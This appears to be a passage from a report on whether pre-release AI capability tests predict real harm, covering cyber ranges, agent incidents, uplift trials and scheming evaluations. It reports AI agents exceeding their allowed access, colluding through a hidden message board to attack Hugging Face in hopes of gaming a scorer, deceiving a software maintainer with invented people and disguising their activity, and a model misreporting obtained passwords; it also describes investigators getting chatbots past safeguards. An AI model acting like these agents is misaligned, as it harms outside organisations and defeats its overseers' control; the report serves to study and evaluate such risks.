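| Model | Attacks completed | Range for true success rate | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 16 |
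| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | not given |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | not given |

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed twice as many attacks as the first, but ten runs are too few to be sure that it was better, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 37 per cent of the time. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave GPT-5.5's result as 2 of 10, while AISI later gave it as 3 of 10, a difference of one run, or ten percentage points. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before.

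Completion rates on a long attack can also rise suddenly because the chances of success at each step multiply, as they do in a long laboratory task. If all 32 steps are equally hard, a completion rate of 30 per cent requires a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step, and a rate of 60 per cent requires 98.4 per cent. A model that is slightly more reliable at each step can therefore complete twice as many attacks without gaining any new skills. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others. But the possibility of a sudden rise is a good reason to also report the average number of steps completed, which rises before the first complete attack.

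### What the range leaves out

AISI concluded from the first Mythos results that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because its test ranges have no staff trying to stop the attack, lack the usual defensive software, and do not penalize an agent for setting off alarms.

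An alert defender could greatly lower a model's success rate, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose each of the 32 steps carries a 5 per cent risk (an invented figure) that someone notices and shuts the attacker out. The chance of getting through all 32 unnoticed is 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. A model that completes 60 per cent of attacks on the undefended range would then complete about 12 per cent.

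That is less reassuring for the public than for any one company, because an attacker can try many companies. If each attempt has a 12 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who attacks 20 similar networks has a better than 90 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Defences reduce the success rate on each target much more than they reduce the chance that somebody becomes a victim.

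The range makes other parts of an attack harder than they would be in practice. The agent works alone, whereas a human attacker could step in when it got stuck. Its computing power is also limited, and AISI expects that more would raise the scores. The first version of Mythos Preview failed the industrial range, but AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

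AISI is now building ranges with active monitoring and defences. The old, undefended ranges would soon have stopped being useful anyway, because models that complete most of the attacks on them are hard to tell apart.

### Flaws in real software

A model has shown ability outside a test when it finds a previously unknown software flaw and the software's maintainers confirm it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. The same model averaged 16 of 32 steps on AISI's range and never completed the attack.

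Anthropic then checked whether the model could use such flaws in an attack. In several hundred attempts, it produced a working attack in only two cases, and both worked only in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its normal protections. A count of confirmed flaws is therefore good evidence that a model can find flaws, but weaker evidence that it can use them to break into a system. Defenders get most of the value from finding a flaw, because the maintainers can fix it whether or not anyone could have exploited it.

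UK AISI also tried the models on its own systems. Over two weeks, its staff used several of them to look for configuration mistakes in a copy of a research platform. They found and fixed several mistakes, including one in the institute's cloud systems that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Experts worked with the models, so the result is evidence about what they can do together rather than what a model can do alone.

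Claims about models that few outsiders can use are harder to check. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software when it announced the model. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored similarly on many cyber benchmarks and had been released without leading to a catastrophe.

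The sceptics are right that a company's description of its own model is weak evidence, especially when the company is selling that model. But a single release without a catastrophe also tells us little, because by the formula for clean records it is compatible with a true risk of up to 95 per cent, at the usual level of confidence. Waiting for a catastrophe is also a poor test, because attacks can do a great deal of damage without anyone tracing them to an AI model.

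### Attacks by people using AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

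Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, so there is little reason to doubt that the group used it. Its other claims are harder to confirm. It did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that other investigators would need to check who was behind the campaign. The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work also depends on how one measures work. An agent issues commands much faster than a person, so it will nearly always do most of the work if work is measured by number of commands, even if the attack succeeded because of the few decisions humans made. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

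Tests of models working alone would not have predicted this campaign. Anthropic detected it in September 2025, seven months before any model completed AISI's range. Sonnet 4.5, which came out later that month, could reliably complete only tasks that take an expert about 15 minutes. But human supervisors can restart a model when it fails, which makes a long attack much easier.

Suppose that a model gets each of 32 steps right 90 per cent of the time. Working alone and without retries, it completes the attack 3 per cent of the time. Now suppose that a person divides the attack into four parts of eight steps and lets the model try each part up to three times. The chance of completing each part rises from 43 to 82 per cent, and the chance of completing the whole attack rises to about 44 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a low score for autonomous attacks is weak evidence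 of safety when skilled people might use the model.

AI's effect on ordinary cybercrime is harder to measure than its role in a single campaign. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for it. Such reports show that criminals use the models, but each covers only the cases that one company found on its own systems. To estimate the effect on crime, researchers would need to know how many intrusions involved AI and how many of those would have happened without it.

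Developers will see even less of what people do with models that anyone can download. AISI found that the best of these matched the cyber scores of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap held for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, downloadable models would match their scores between August and November 2026, though AISI cautions that its results do not predict this. A rise in attacks after that would be some evidence that the scores predict real attacks, but investigators could not rely on developers' records to tell which models the attackers had used.

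### Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them began communicating through an improvised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

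The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, and OpenAI linked the alert to the intrusion the next day.

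Both companies agree that the break-in happened, and Hugging Face discovered it independently. The agent counts come from Wijk and colleagues, of the safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, read many of the agents' transcripts and took no payment. However, OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their findings are better supported than OpenAI's account alone, but they don't cover the earlier warning signs or the attack on OpenAI's own cluster.

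In the outside inquiry, Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had first described them as trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the required answers. They believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face to find a way around that check.

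They were wrong about the scorer. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Someone looking only at those scores could not have known that another company had been attacked.

The tests before July had been right about the models' ability. OpenAI noted in its first announcement that AISI had found models such as GPT-5.6 Sol increasingly able to carry out long, complex attacks, and concluded that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". One successful attack supports that claim, but it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed. The conditions were also very different from those on AISI's range, where a single agent starts inside an undefended network. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents shared discoveries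 and computing power. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have.

There had also been signs of what the models might do. In METR's tests in June, GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated unusually often. An internal research model, which OpenAI describes as similar in scale, did most of the damage in July. In late May, OpenAI staff had also seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Nobody had used these observations to estimate how likely a real attack was. One of the outside investigators later wrote about the attack in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

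### Two more cases

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that the company used only internally. The news agency Anadolu reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

Earlier tests had suggested that models like these could break into real organisations. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks over Mythos Preview, which could already take over a simulated network. The scores are less informative about Opus 4.7, whose predecessor, Opus 4.6, never completed the 32-step attack in AISI's range. If Opus 4.7 was only slightly better, then a model can fail to complete the range and still break into a real organisation, because some organisations are much easier to break into than the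 range is to complete.

AISI's *Incident Report* gives the most detailed account of how often agents behave like this. It describes 122 runs with seven models on two ranges in late July. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people or organisations.

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Scientific American notes that the agents had internet access from the start,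 so they did not break out of AISI's isolated test systems.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that 21 per cent rate would be about 10 to 36 per cent. But one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the 43 runs amount to fewer separate trials and the real uncertainty is larger.

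Before the incident, AISI had good evidence of what these models could do. It had less reason to expect that they would do it to outsiders, because it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, since it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. AISI's separate study of cheating should make other testers less confident that such models can do without one. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in that study tried to get around the rules of its hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

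### What a model can do and what it does unasked

In the summer's incidents, nobody had asked the agents to attack real systems. They did it as a way of completing the tasks they had been given. Whether an agent does this depends on its propensity as well as its ability. The expected number of harmful events can be written as

expected events = *N* × *u* × *s*

where *N* is the number of runs, *u* the share of runs in which an agent attempts something harmful unasked, and *s* the chance that such an attempt succeeds. A range helps to estimate *s*. It can be perfectly accurate about that and still leave *u* unknown.

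AISI's and OpenAI's cases differ mainly in *s*. Mythos 5 made unsanctioned attempts in about a fifth of its runs at AISI, but the most serious ones failed because people were careful. At Hugging Face, the agents succeeded. A developer with only the range scores could have roughly estimated how dangerous an attempt could be, but not how many attempts to expect.

Rare behaviour matters when *N* is large. If a developer watches 100 runs and sees no unsanctioned attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That would mean roughly 600 attempts among 20,000 agents. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without an attack, in conditions similar to those that provoke the behaviour.

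Even that calculation assumes that agents do not influence each other. During the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. OpenAI reports that some refused to take part. An agent that would behave well alone may not do so when hundreds of others are already attacking, so testing single agents may underestimate *u*.

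Impossible tasks seem to play an important part in this misbehaviour. In OpenAI's test, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. AISI found that a mistake in its instructions had led some agents to believe they could not succeed by permitted means. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task.

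Testers could measure *u* by giving agents impossible tasks on a closed network, with a tempting but forbidden way out, and counting how often the agents take it. They would have to read the transcripts to tell whether an agent had done so. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed examples are enough to show that dangerous behaviour occurs, so a search for it should above all avoid missing cases. A developer who wants to compare models or set a threshold also needs to know how often the behaviour occurs.

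The threat models behind most cyber tests also left out this route to harm. They focus on people misusing a model after its release, so developers run the tests first and then decide on safeguards. In July, the tests themselves caused the harm, in some cases with models that no outside user could reach. AISI now warns that agents in research settings may cause harm, as well as people who misuse public models. A release threshold cannot prevent harm in research settings, however accurate the score, because the model can do damage before anyone applies the threshold.

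### The developers' reply

OpenAI argues that the agents behaved this way under conditions its customers never encounter. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate can be more than 100 times lower when the model uses the same instructions and software as ChatGPT. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. AISI likewise stresses that the versions it tested were not on sale and that there was no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

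This is a good reason not to treat AISI's 21 per cent as the rate for ordinary users. Few of them ask an agent to solve an impossible hacking task, and none can switch off the developer's filters as AISI did. But a hundredfold reduction could still leave a serious problem. If an agent misbehaved in 10 per cent of runs under test conditions, it would do so in 0.1 per cent with the released set-up, or 1,000 times in a million similar tasks. OpenAI's figure also comes from a test it designed after it knew what had gone wrong, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the test.

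Organisations that an agent attacks during a test face the test version of the model, so the difference in settings does not protect them. Developers also use their most capable models internally, sometimes for months before release, and will keep testing them with reduced safeguards to find out what they can do. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools during trial-and-error training or tests.

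It is less clear how far the agents' behaviour would carry over to ordinary work. AISI has mixed evidence on whether its agents knew they were dealing with real people or thought the scenario was invented. If they thought it was invented, they might behave better in a real job. In the Hugging Face case, though, some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking a real outside company, probably without permission, and carried on.

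## From a capability to actual harm

The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without a human attacker, but most of the harms that developers test for would need one. The attacker has to want to cause harm and have the skills, materials and time that the model cannot supply. They also have to get past the model's safeguards, and then any suppliers, police or network defenders who might stop them. Even a successful attack may do little damage.

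Some people are willing to use AI to cause harm. Gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, according to authorities cited in ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The same article mentions users in Yemen who tried to build missiles with one company's model and failed. Neither example shows how much difference the AI made. The gunmen might have attacked without it, and the missile builders may have failed because of the model's safeguards or for some other reason.

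In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy describes three obstacles to biological weapons: the taboo against using them, the difficulty of biology for any beginner, and the need for practical skills that people have historically learned through something like an apprenticeship. Capability tests provide some evidence about the second and third obstacles but none about the first. The historical record doesn't help much either, because it contains few cases. The Center's *Going Viral* cites a database that listed only 107 bioterrorist incidents as of its last update in 2017.

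### Counting attackers

The number of successful attacks to expect depends on how many people try and how likely each is to succeed. If *N*ᵢ people of kind *i* try each year, and each has a chance *p*ᵢ of succeeding, then

expected successful attacks = *N*₁*p*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂ + …

Suppose that 1,000 novices and 20 trained people attempt the same kind of attack each year, and that a new model multiplies the novices' chance of success by 10 and the trained people's by 1.5.

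| | Attempts a year | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Trained people | 20 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 in 100 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The novices get far more uplift, but the trained people account for slightly more of the added attacks. Overall, the chance of at least one success in a year rises from about 19 to 33 per cent.

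If *u* is the uplift, AI adds *Np*(*u* − 1) successes in a group. Before AI, *Np* was 0.2 for the trained people and 0.01 for the novices, so the same uplift would add 20 times as many successes among the trained people. A developer who ranked two models by uplift alone could therefore rank the less harmful one higher. The smaller uplift is also harder to detect. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate, let alone a 1.5-fold rise.

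The ranking also depends on numbers that nobody knows. If there were 2,000 novices instead of 1,000, novices would account for 0.18 added successes and become the larger problem. A model might also lead people to try who otherwise never would have. If 10,000 novices tried because the attack had become easier, the expected number of successes among them would be one a year, ten times the figure in the table. An uplift trial cannot measure this effect, because the organisers decide how many people take part.

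The ranking can change again depending on how many people each attack kills. If an average attack by a trained person killed ten times as many people as one by a novice, the model would add about eleven times as many expected deaths through trained people as through novices.

Some researchers have tried to replace invented numbers like these with estimates. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model with six parameters, based on past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. Under its assumptions, AI raises the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. The calculation shows which assumptions matter, but many of the inputs are still judgments.

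### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, compared the danger from many people with few resources to that from a handful of powerful actors. In their model, an attacker must complete a series of independent steps. More powerful actors are more likely to complete each step, but there are far fewer of them. The model implies that if an attack happens, a powerful actor was probably responsible, but that weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

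A simplified example shows why. Suppose that weak attackers have a 30 per cent chance of completing each step and strong attackers have a 90 per cent chance, but there are 1,000 times as many weak attackers. If an attack takes eight steps, a strong attacker is 3⁸, or 6,561, times as likely to complete it. This outweighs the difference in numbers, so strong attackers account for about 87 per cent of successful attacks. Their share falls to about 7 per cent if the attack takes only four steps. A model that does whole steps for its users could therefore change which group carries out most of the successful attacks, even if it gives everyone the same help.

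Sandberg and Nelson also found that if some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit on attackers. Montague (2023) builds on this in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*. He argues that for a new organism capable of global catastrophe, establishing how it would spread outside a laboratory is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it. In his view, only an actor with great resources could do this, and AI would not help much because the necessary information is not in the organism's design.

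Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who, he says, see most of the danger as coming from weak actors. Their abstract supports that reading only when there are few steps. Montague's figure for the difficulty is a theoretical judgment, and he says empirical data are lacking. His argument also covers only new organisms with global effects, so it offers little reassurance about smaller attacks with known agents.

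*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. It attributes most of the risk to poorly resourced people and groups, because many of them would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. Trials with novices therefore cover the most important group if the essay is right, but provide little evidence about the worst catastrophes if Montague is right.

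### Finding the bottleneck

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of success at each of the first four but only a 2 per cent chance at the last, which is the bottleneck. The chance of completing the attack is about 0.8 per cent. Help that made the first four steps certain to succeed would raise it to 2 per cent. Help that raised the chance at the last step from 2 to 20 per cent would raise the total to about 8 per cent.

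A test that covered only the first four steps would give the perfect helper full marks and the other model no credit, even though the other model is four times as dangerous. To predict harm, a test has to measure the step where attackers fail.

But the easier steps can also matter. If a novice had a 10 per cent chance of completing the first step and AI made success there certain, the chance of completing the attack would rise tenfold, even with the last step unchanged. The bottleneck limits the overall chance of success, but how much AI raises that chance depends on what each kind of attacker could already do. A planning test might therefore be informative about novices but not about trained people, who can already plan.

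Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages, which depend on information, while the later ones depend more on materials and practised skill. No test on their list is specific to the delivery stage. A model could therefore score very high on question sets but make little difference to the chance of a complete attack.

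Attackers can sometimes get around a bottleneck. If there are three independent ways to complete a step, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, someone who can try all three has a 14 per cent chance. Anterola and colleagues warn that treating such a step as a single obstacle understates the risk. They also expect laboratory automation and better biological design tools to weaken some physical barriers. A test designed around the bottleneck in 2025 may therefore measure the wrong step a few years later.

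In cybersecurity, researchers have begun to locate the bottlenecks. Anterola and colleagues cite a study of ransomware attacks that found AI helped most with getting into a network and running code there. On the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step cyber range, however, agents had the most trouble moving between machines and getting data out. Both results may be right because the scenarios differ, but an estimate of how much AI helps attackers in one could be badly wrong for the other.

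Defenders can also create bottlenecks. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* sets out the steps that lead to biological harm so that policymakers can intervene at several of them. If a new control outside the model stops most attempts, the same capability score will correspond to less harm.

### Two proposals for thresholds

Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to decide where their proposed common thresholds are needed. They add the size of the harm to the attacker calculation:

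expected harm = *N* × *p* × *h*

Here *h* is the harm from each successful attack. They calculate this for each type of attack with and without AI, add up the differences, and multiply the total by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access over the internet, less for restricted access, and possibly more for a model that anyone can download.

One analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). It calculates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To keep the added cost below $1 billion a year, access controls would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5 per cent of what it would be with public access.

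The release factors are the weakest inputs, because Anterola and colleagues chose them without a source. They also chose how to divide the $500 billion among types of attack so that the parts would add up to that total, and they assumed that AI does not help defenders. About 73 per cent of the added harm comes from low-skilled crime such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. If defensive AI offset three quarters of the added harm from low-skilled crime, the total added harm would fall to about $31 billion. They rely only on the conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm, which leaves a wide margin for error.

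Regardless of these dollar figures, the proposed threshold would require a developer to strengthen safeguards once a model could complete the 32-step range at least some of the time within a fixed computing budget. But the range tests skilled attacks on company networks, while most of the estimated harm comes from low-skilled crime. The test could therefore be accurate for the attacks it simulates and still be a poor guide to total harm.

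The statistical rule also does less than Anterola and colleagues intend. They would flag a model only if the lower limit of the confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero, so that one lucky run could not decide the result. With the method they specify, however, a single success always puts the lower limit above zero. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25 per cent. The rule could also miss a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time, which would have a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten attempts.

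They do not set a threshold for biology, but they would like to flag a model if simulations based on expert estimates showed, for example, a doubling in the chance of a successful attack, with the gain concentrated at the bottlenecks. Those estimates do not yet exist. Even if they did, there is almost no record of sophisticated attacks to check them against.

The suggested doubling comes from Anthropic, which used it as a warning level in its trials with experts. The ratios for Claude Opus 4 (1.82) and Opus 4.5 (1.97) had no confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether either model's true ratio was below 2. A written plan that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to work.

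Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, start from a trial with people instead. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, had 527 novices write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most of the novices had some relevant coursework but no degree in the field. One group used only public tools, and another also had an unreleased model. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

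Uplift counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the length of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. The framework also has three supporting criteria, which concern whether the model's instructions reach expert level, how often it gives technical instructions, and how likely experts think the plans are to succeed. A model crosses the threshold only if it meets all of them.

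| Field | Rated expert-level with the model | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological plans were about equally likely to get an expert-level rating, but only the radiological ones showed material uplift. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have concluded that the model was equally dangerous in both fields.

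The framework's weakest assumption is that experts can judge how likely a plan is to succeed without anyone carrying it out. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and consider the assumption unavoidable, since no one can ethically test the plans.

The size requirement can also miss large relative increases when success is rare. An increase from 1 to 5 per cent is fivefold, but it is only four percentage points, short of the required ten. Neither group in the invented example above would come close to ten points. The framework could still detect such a model through its ratings of accuracy or completeness, but not through the chance of success, which matters most for expected harm.

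The trial also had no group that revised its plans on a second day without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans could be due to the extra day. Requiring uplift in new plans as well makes a false alarm less likely but a miss more likely. The trial excluded trained people, so it covers only one row of the attacker table.

### Four chatbots and the government's investigators

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, published results from a test of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Investigators posing as ordinary users asked two of the chatbots for help with a bomb attack and the other two for help with an attack on the electricity grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), all four chatbots at first refused requests or applied other safeguards,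 but the investigators got past these and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

The GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable" after research, site visits and conversations with experts. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that experts thought the bombs would explode and the grid attacks would have an effect. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions mistakes in the plans, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a date that did not match any scheduled event.

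This is good evidence that determined users could get past the safeguards in the spring of 2026, and that some of the information they obtained was accurate. It is much weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody attempted the same plans without AI. Anthropic raised this objection, and the GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its work. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) says that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months, but the test did not measure that difference.

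Comparison groups matter because expert-level help from a model does not always produce material uplift. Gupta and colleagues found expert-level help in all four fields but material uplift in only one. They also describe an earlier test by the research organisation RAND, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. Experts found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, though the test was small and used models from 2023.

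The investigators also added to the plans from outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify which details had come from ChatGPT. A novice might not have noticed what was missing or wrong. The GAO ran each chatbot only once and agreed that four tests were too few to draw statistical conclusions or compare the companies.

An attacker with a plan that experts consider viable must still carry out most of the attack. The GAO's Kevin Walsh told Cybernews that a chatbot cannot go to the store for its user. The GAO stressed that it had assessed help with planning and that an attack's success would depend on other circumstances. In the attacker calculation, the test provides some evidence about one part of *p*, the chance of success, but none about *N*, the number of people who would try.

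All four companies said they had strengthened their safeguards since the test. OpenAI gave its newer GPT-6 Astra model the requests behind 325 responses and reported more refusals and safer answers, though no outsider has verified this. If nobody carries out such an attack with these chatbots in the next few years, that will not show whether the GAO was right about the versions it tested.

### When a flag prevents the harm it predicts

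The same difficulty arises whenever a developer acts on a test. After the trial by Gupta and colleagues, Amazon changed the model's training and its content filters before wider release. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer crossed the threshold. If the radiological result was correct, these measures may have prevented an attack. But an observer would most likely see no attack whether the result was correct or a false alarm.

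A year without a serious attack is only weak evidence that a flag was wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a flag has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, releasing the system without safeguards carries a 10 per cent risk of a serious attack within a year, and safeguards cut that risk to 1 per cent. If it is wrong, there is no risk. After a year without an attack, the probability that the flag was right would fall to 47 per cent if the system had no safeguards, and to 49.7 per cent if it had them.

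Toxicologists have a similar problem, since a drug that a company drops after a bad test result never reaches patients. They could recognise the hERG screen's false alarm about verapamil because doctors were already prescribing the drug.

A sceptic can fairly object that this makes alarms impossible to refute, because a developer can say that an attack justifies its worry and that the absence of one shows its safeguards worked. A company could use this reasoning to defend any threshold indefinitely, to make its products seem more powerful, or to argue for rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

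The objection is a good reason not to count years without an incident as support for a flag. But it does not show that the flag was wrong, and removing the safeguards to find out could be disastrous. A developer can partly answer the objection by saying in advance what evidence would lead it to withdraw the flag. For example, it might withdraw the flag if a larger version of the laboratory trial with beginners, again with the safety classifiers off, found no meaningful uplift at the suspected bottleneck.

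Developers can also learn from the requests their safeguards block. The number of serious attempts gives a rough minimum for *N*, though it misses people who go undetected and may include researchers or curious users. Experts could examine a sample of these requests and judge whether the model's answer without safeguards would have given the person what they lacked. If almost all the blocked users lacked materials or basic laboratory skills, the flag would look less important.

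If many people get past a model's safeguards and none of them makes progress towards an attack, that is stronger evidence that the test was wrong to flag the model than an absence of harm would be if the safeguards had held. Developers therefore need to record how often their safeguards fail as well as how often they work. They could also run current tests on older models that they released with weaker protections, to see whether the tests would have flagged any that people used for years without apparent harm.

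Downloadable models provide the closest comparison to a world without safeguards, because users can remove the refusals. Suppose a closed model is flagged at a certain score and a downloadable model later reaches the same score. If attacks of the predicted kind then increase, that is evidence for the threshold. If they don't increase despite years of wide use, the threshold was probably too low or the test measured the wrong thing.

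Such a comparison would be imperfect. Some developers release downloadable models only after judging them safe, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so the most dangerous models may be missing. Defenders may also have improved their systems by the time a downloadable model catches up. Reports of attacks may not identify the model used. For example, ABC News links to an FBI report that attackers have automated computer intrusions with an open-source AI tool, but such a tool may run on a model that isn't downloadable.

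Cyberattacks are common enough that researchers could look for a change within months if they had good records of which attacks involved AI. In biology, they would have to wait much longer. GovAI estimates a 1 per cent annual chance of an epidemic for an unprotected model, and it would take nearly 300 years without an epidemic to reject that estimate with 95 per cent confidence.

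## Whether tests before release foretell what comes later

Checking a biology test against real-world harm would take three centuries, so researchers have checked tests against results that arrive sooner. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, compared its early-warning tests with later tests of the danger itself and found that the warnings were mostly poor. OpenAI forecast how often its new models would misbehave with ordinary ChatGPT users, then counted what happened. Its forecasts were often close, but only for misbehaviour common enough to measure.

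### Apollo's check on its own precursors

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is about *scheming*, in which a model pursues hidden aims against the wishes of its developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo wrote precursor tests for two abilities it thought a scheming model would need: reasoning about itself and keeping track of what someone else knows. In December, it published tests of scheming itself, in which a model has a goal, discovers that its developers or users want something else, and has a chance to deceive or undermine them.

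Every task came in an easy, a medium and a hard version. In one precursor task, the model had to write an email containing a word that a filter kept blocking, so it first had to take the word off the filter's list. The easy instructions explained the filter, the medium ones hinted that something was wrong, and the hard ones did not mention the filter. Apollo ran each test 100 times on each of 22 models.

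The paper then looked for a precursor score that could serve as an alarm, testing a ten-by-ten grid of threshold pairs at each level of difficulty. A good alarm would catch every model that did well on the scheming tests. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high (0.85 out of 1, for example) that the result was almost trivial. Many of the more useful pairs missed models.

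Models should also score higher on an easier ability than on the one it precedes. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. Apollo then used a straight line to predict scheming scores from precursor scores. The predictions were poor, though better between easy versions than between medium or hard ones. Apollo concluded that the easy precursors were somewhat useful, that the hard ones were neutral or "actively misleading", and that predictions this weak were clearly not good enough for high-stakes decisions.

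The hard precursors seem to have failed because they depended on a single odd insight, that something was altering the model's output. Models rarely have reason to check for this, so even very capable ones did not and scored zero. Those scores had little to do with whether the models could scheme.

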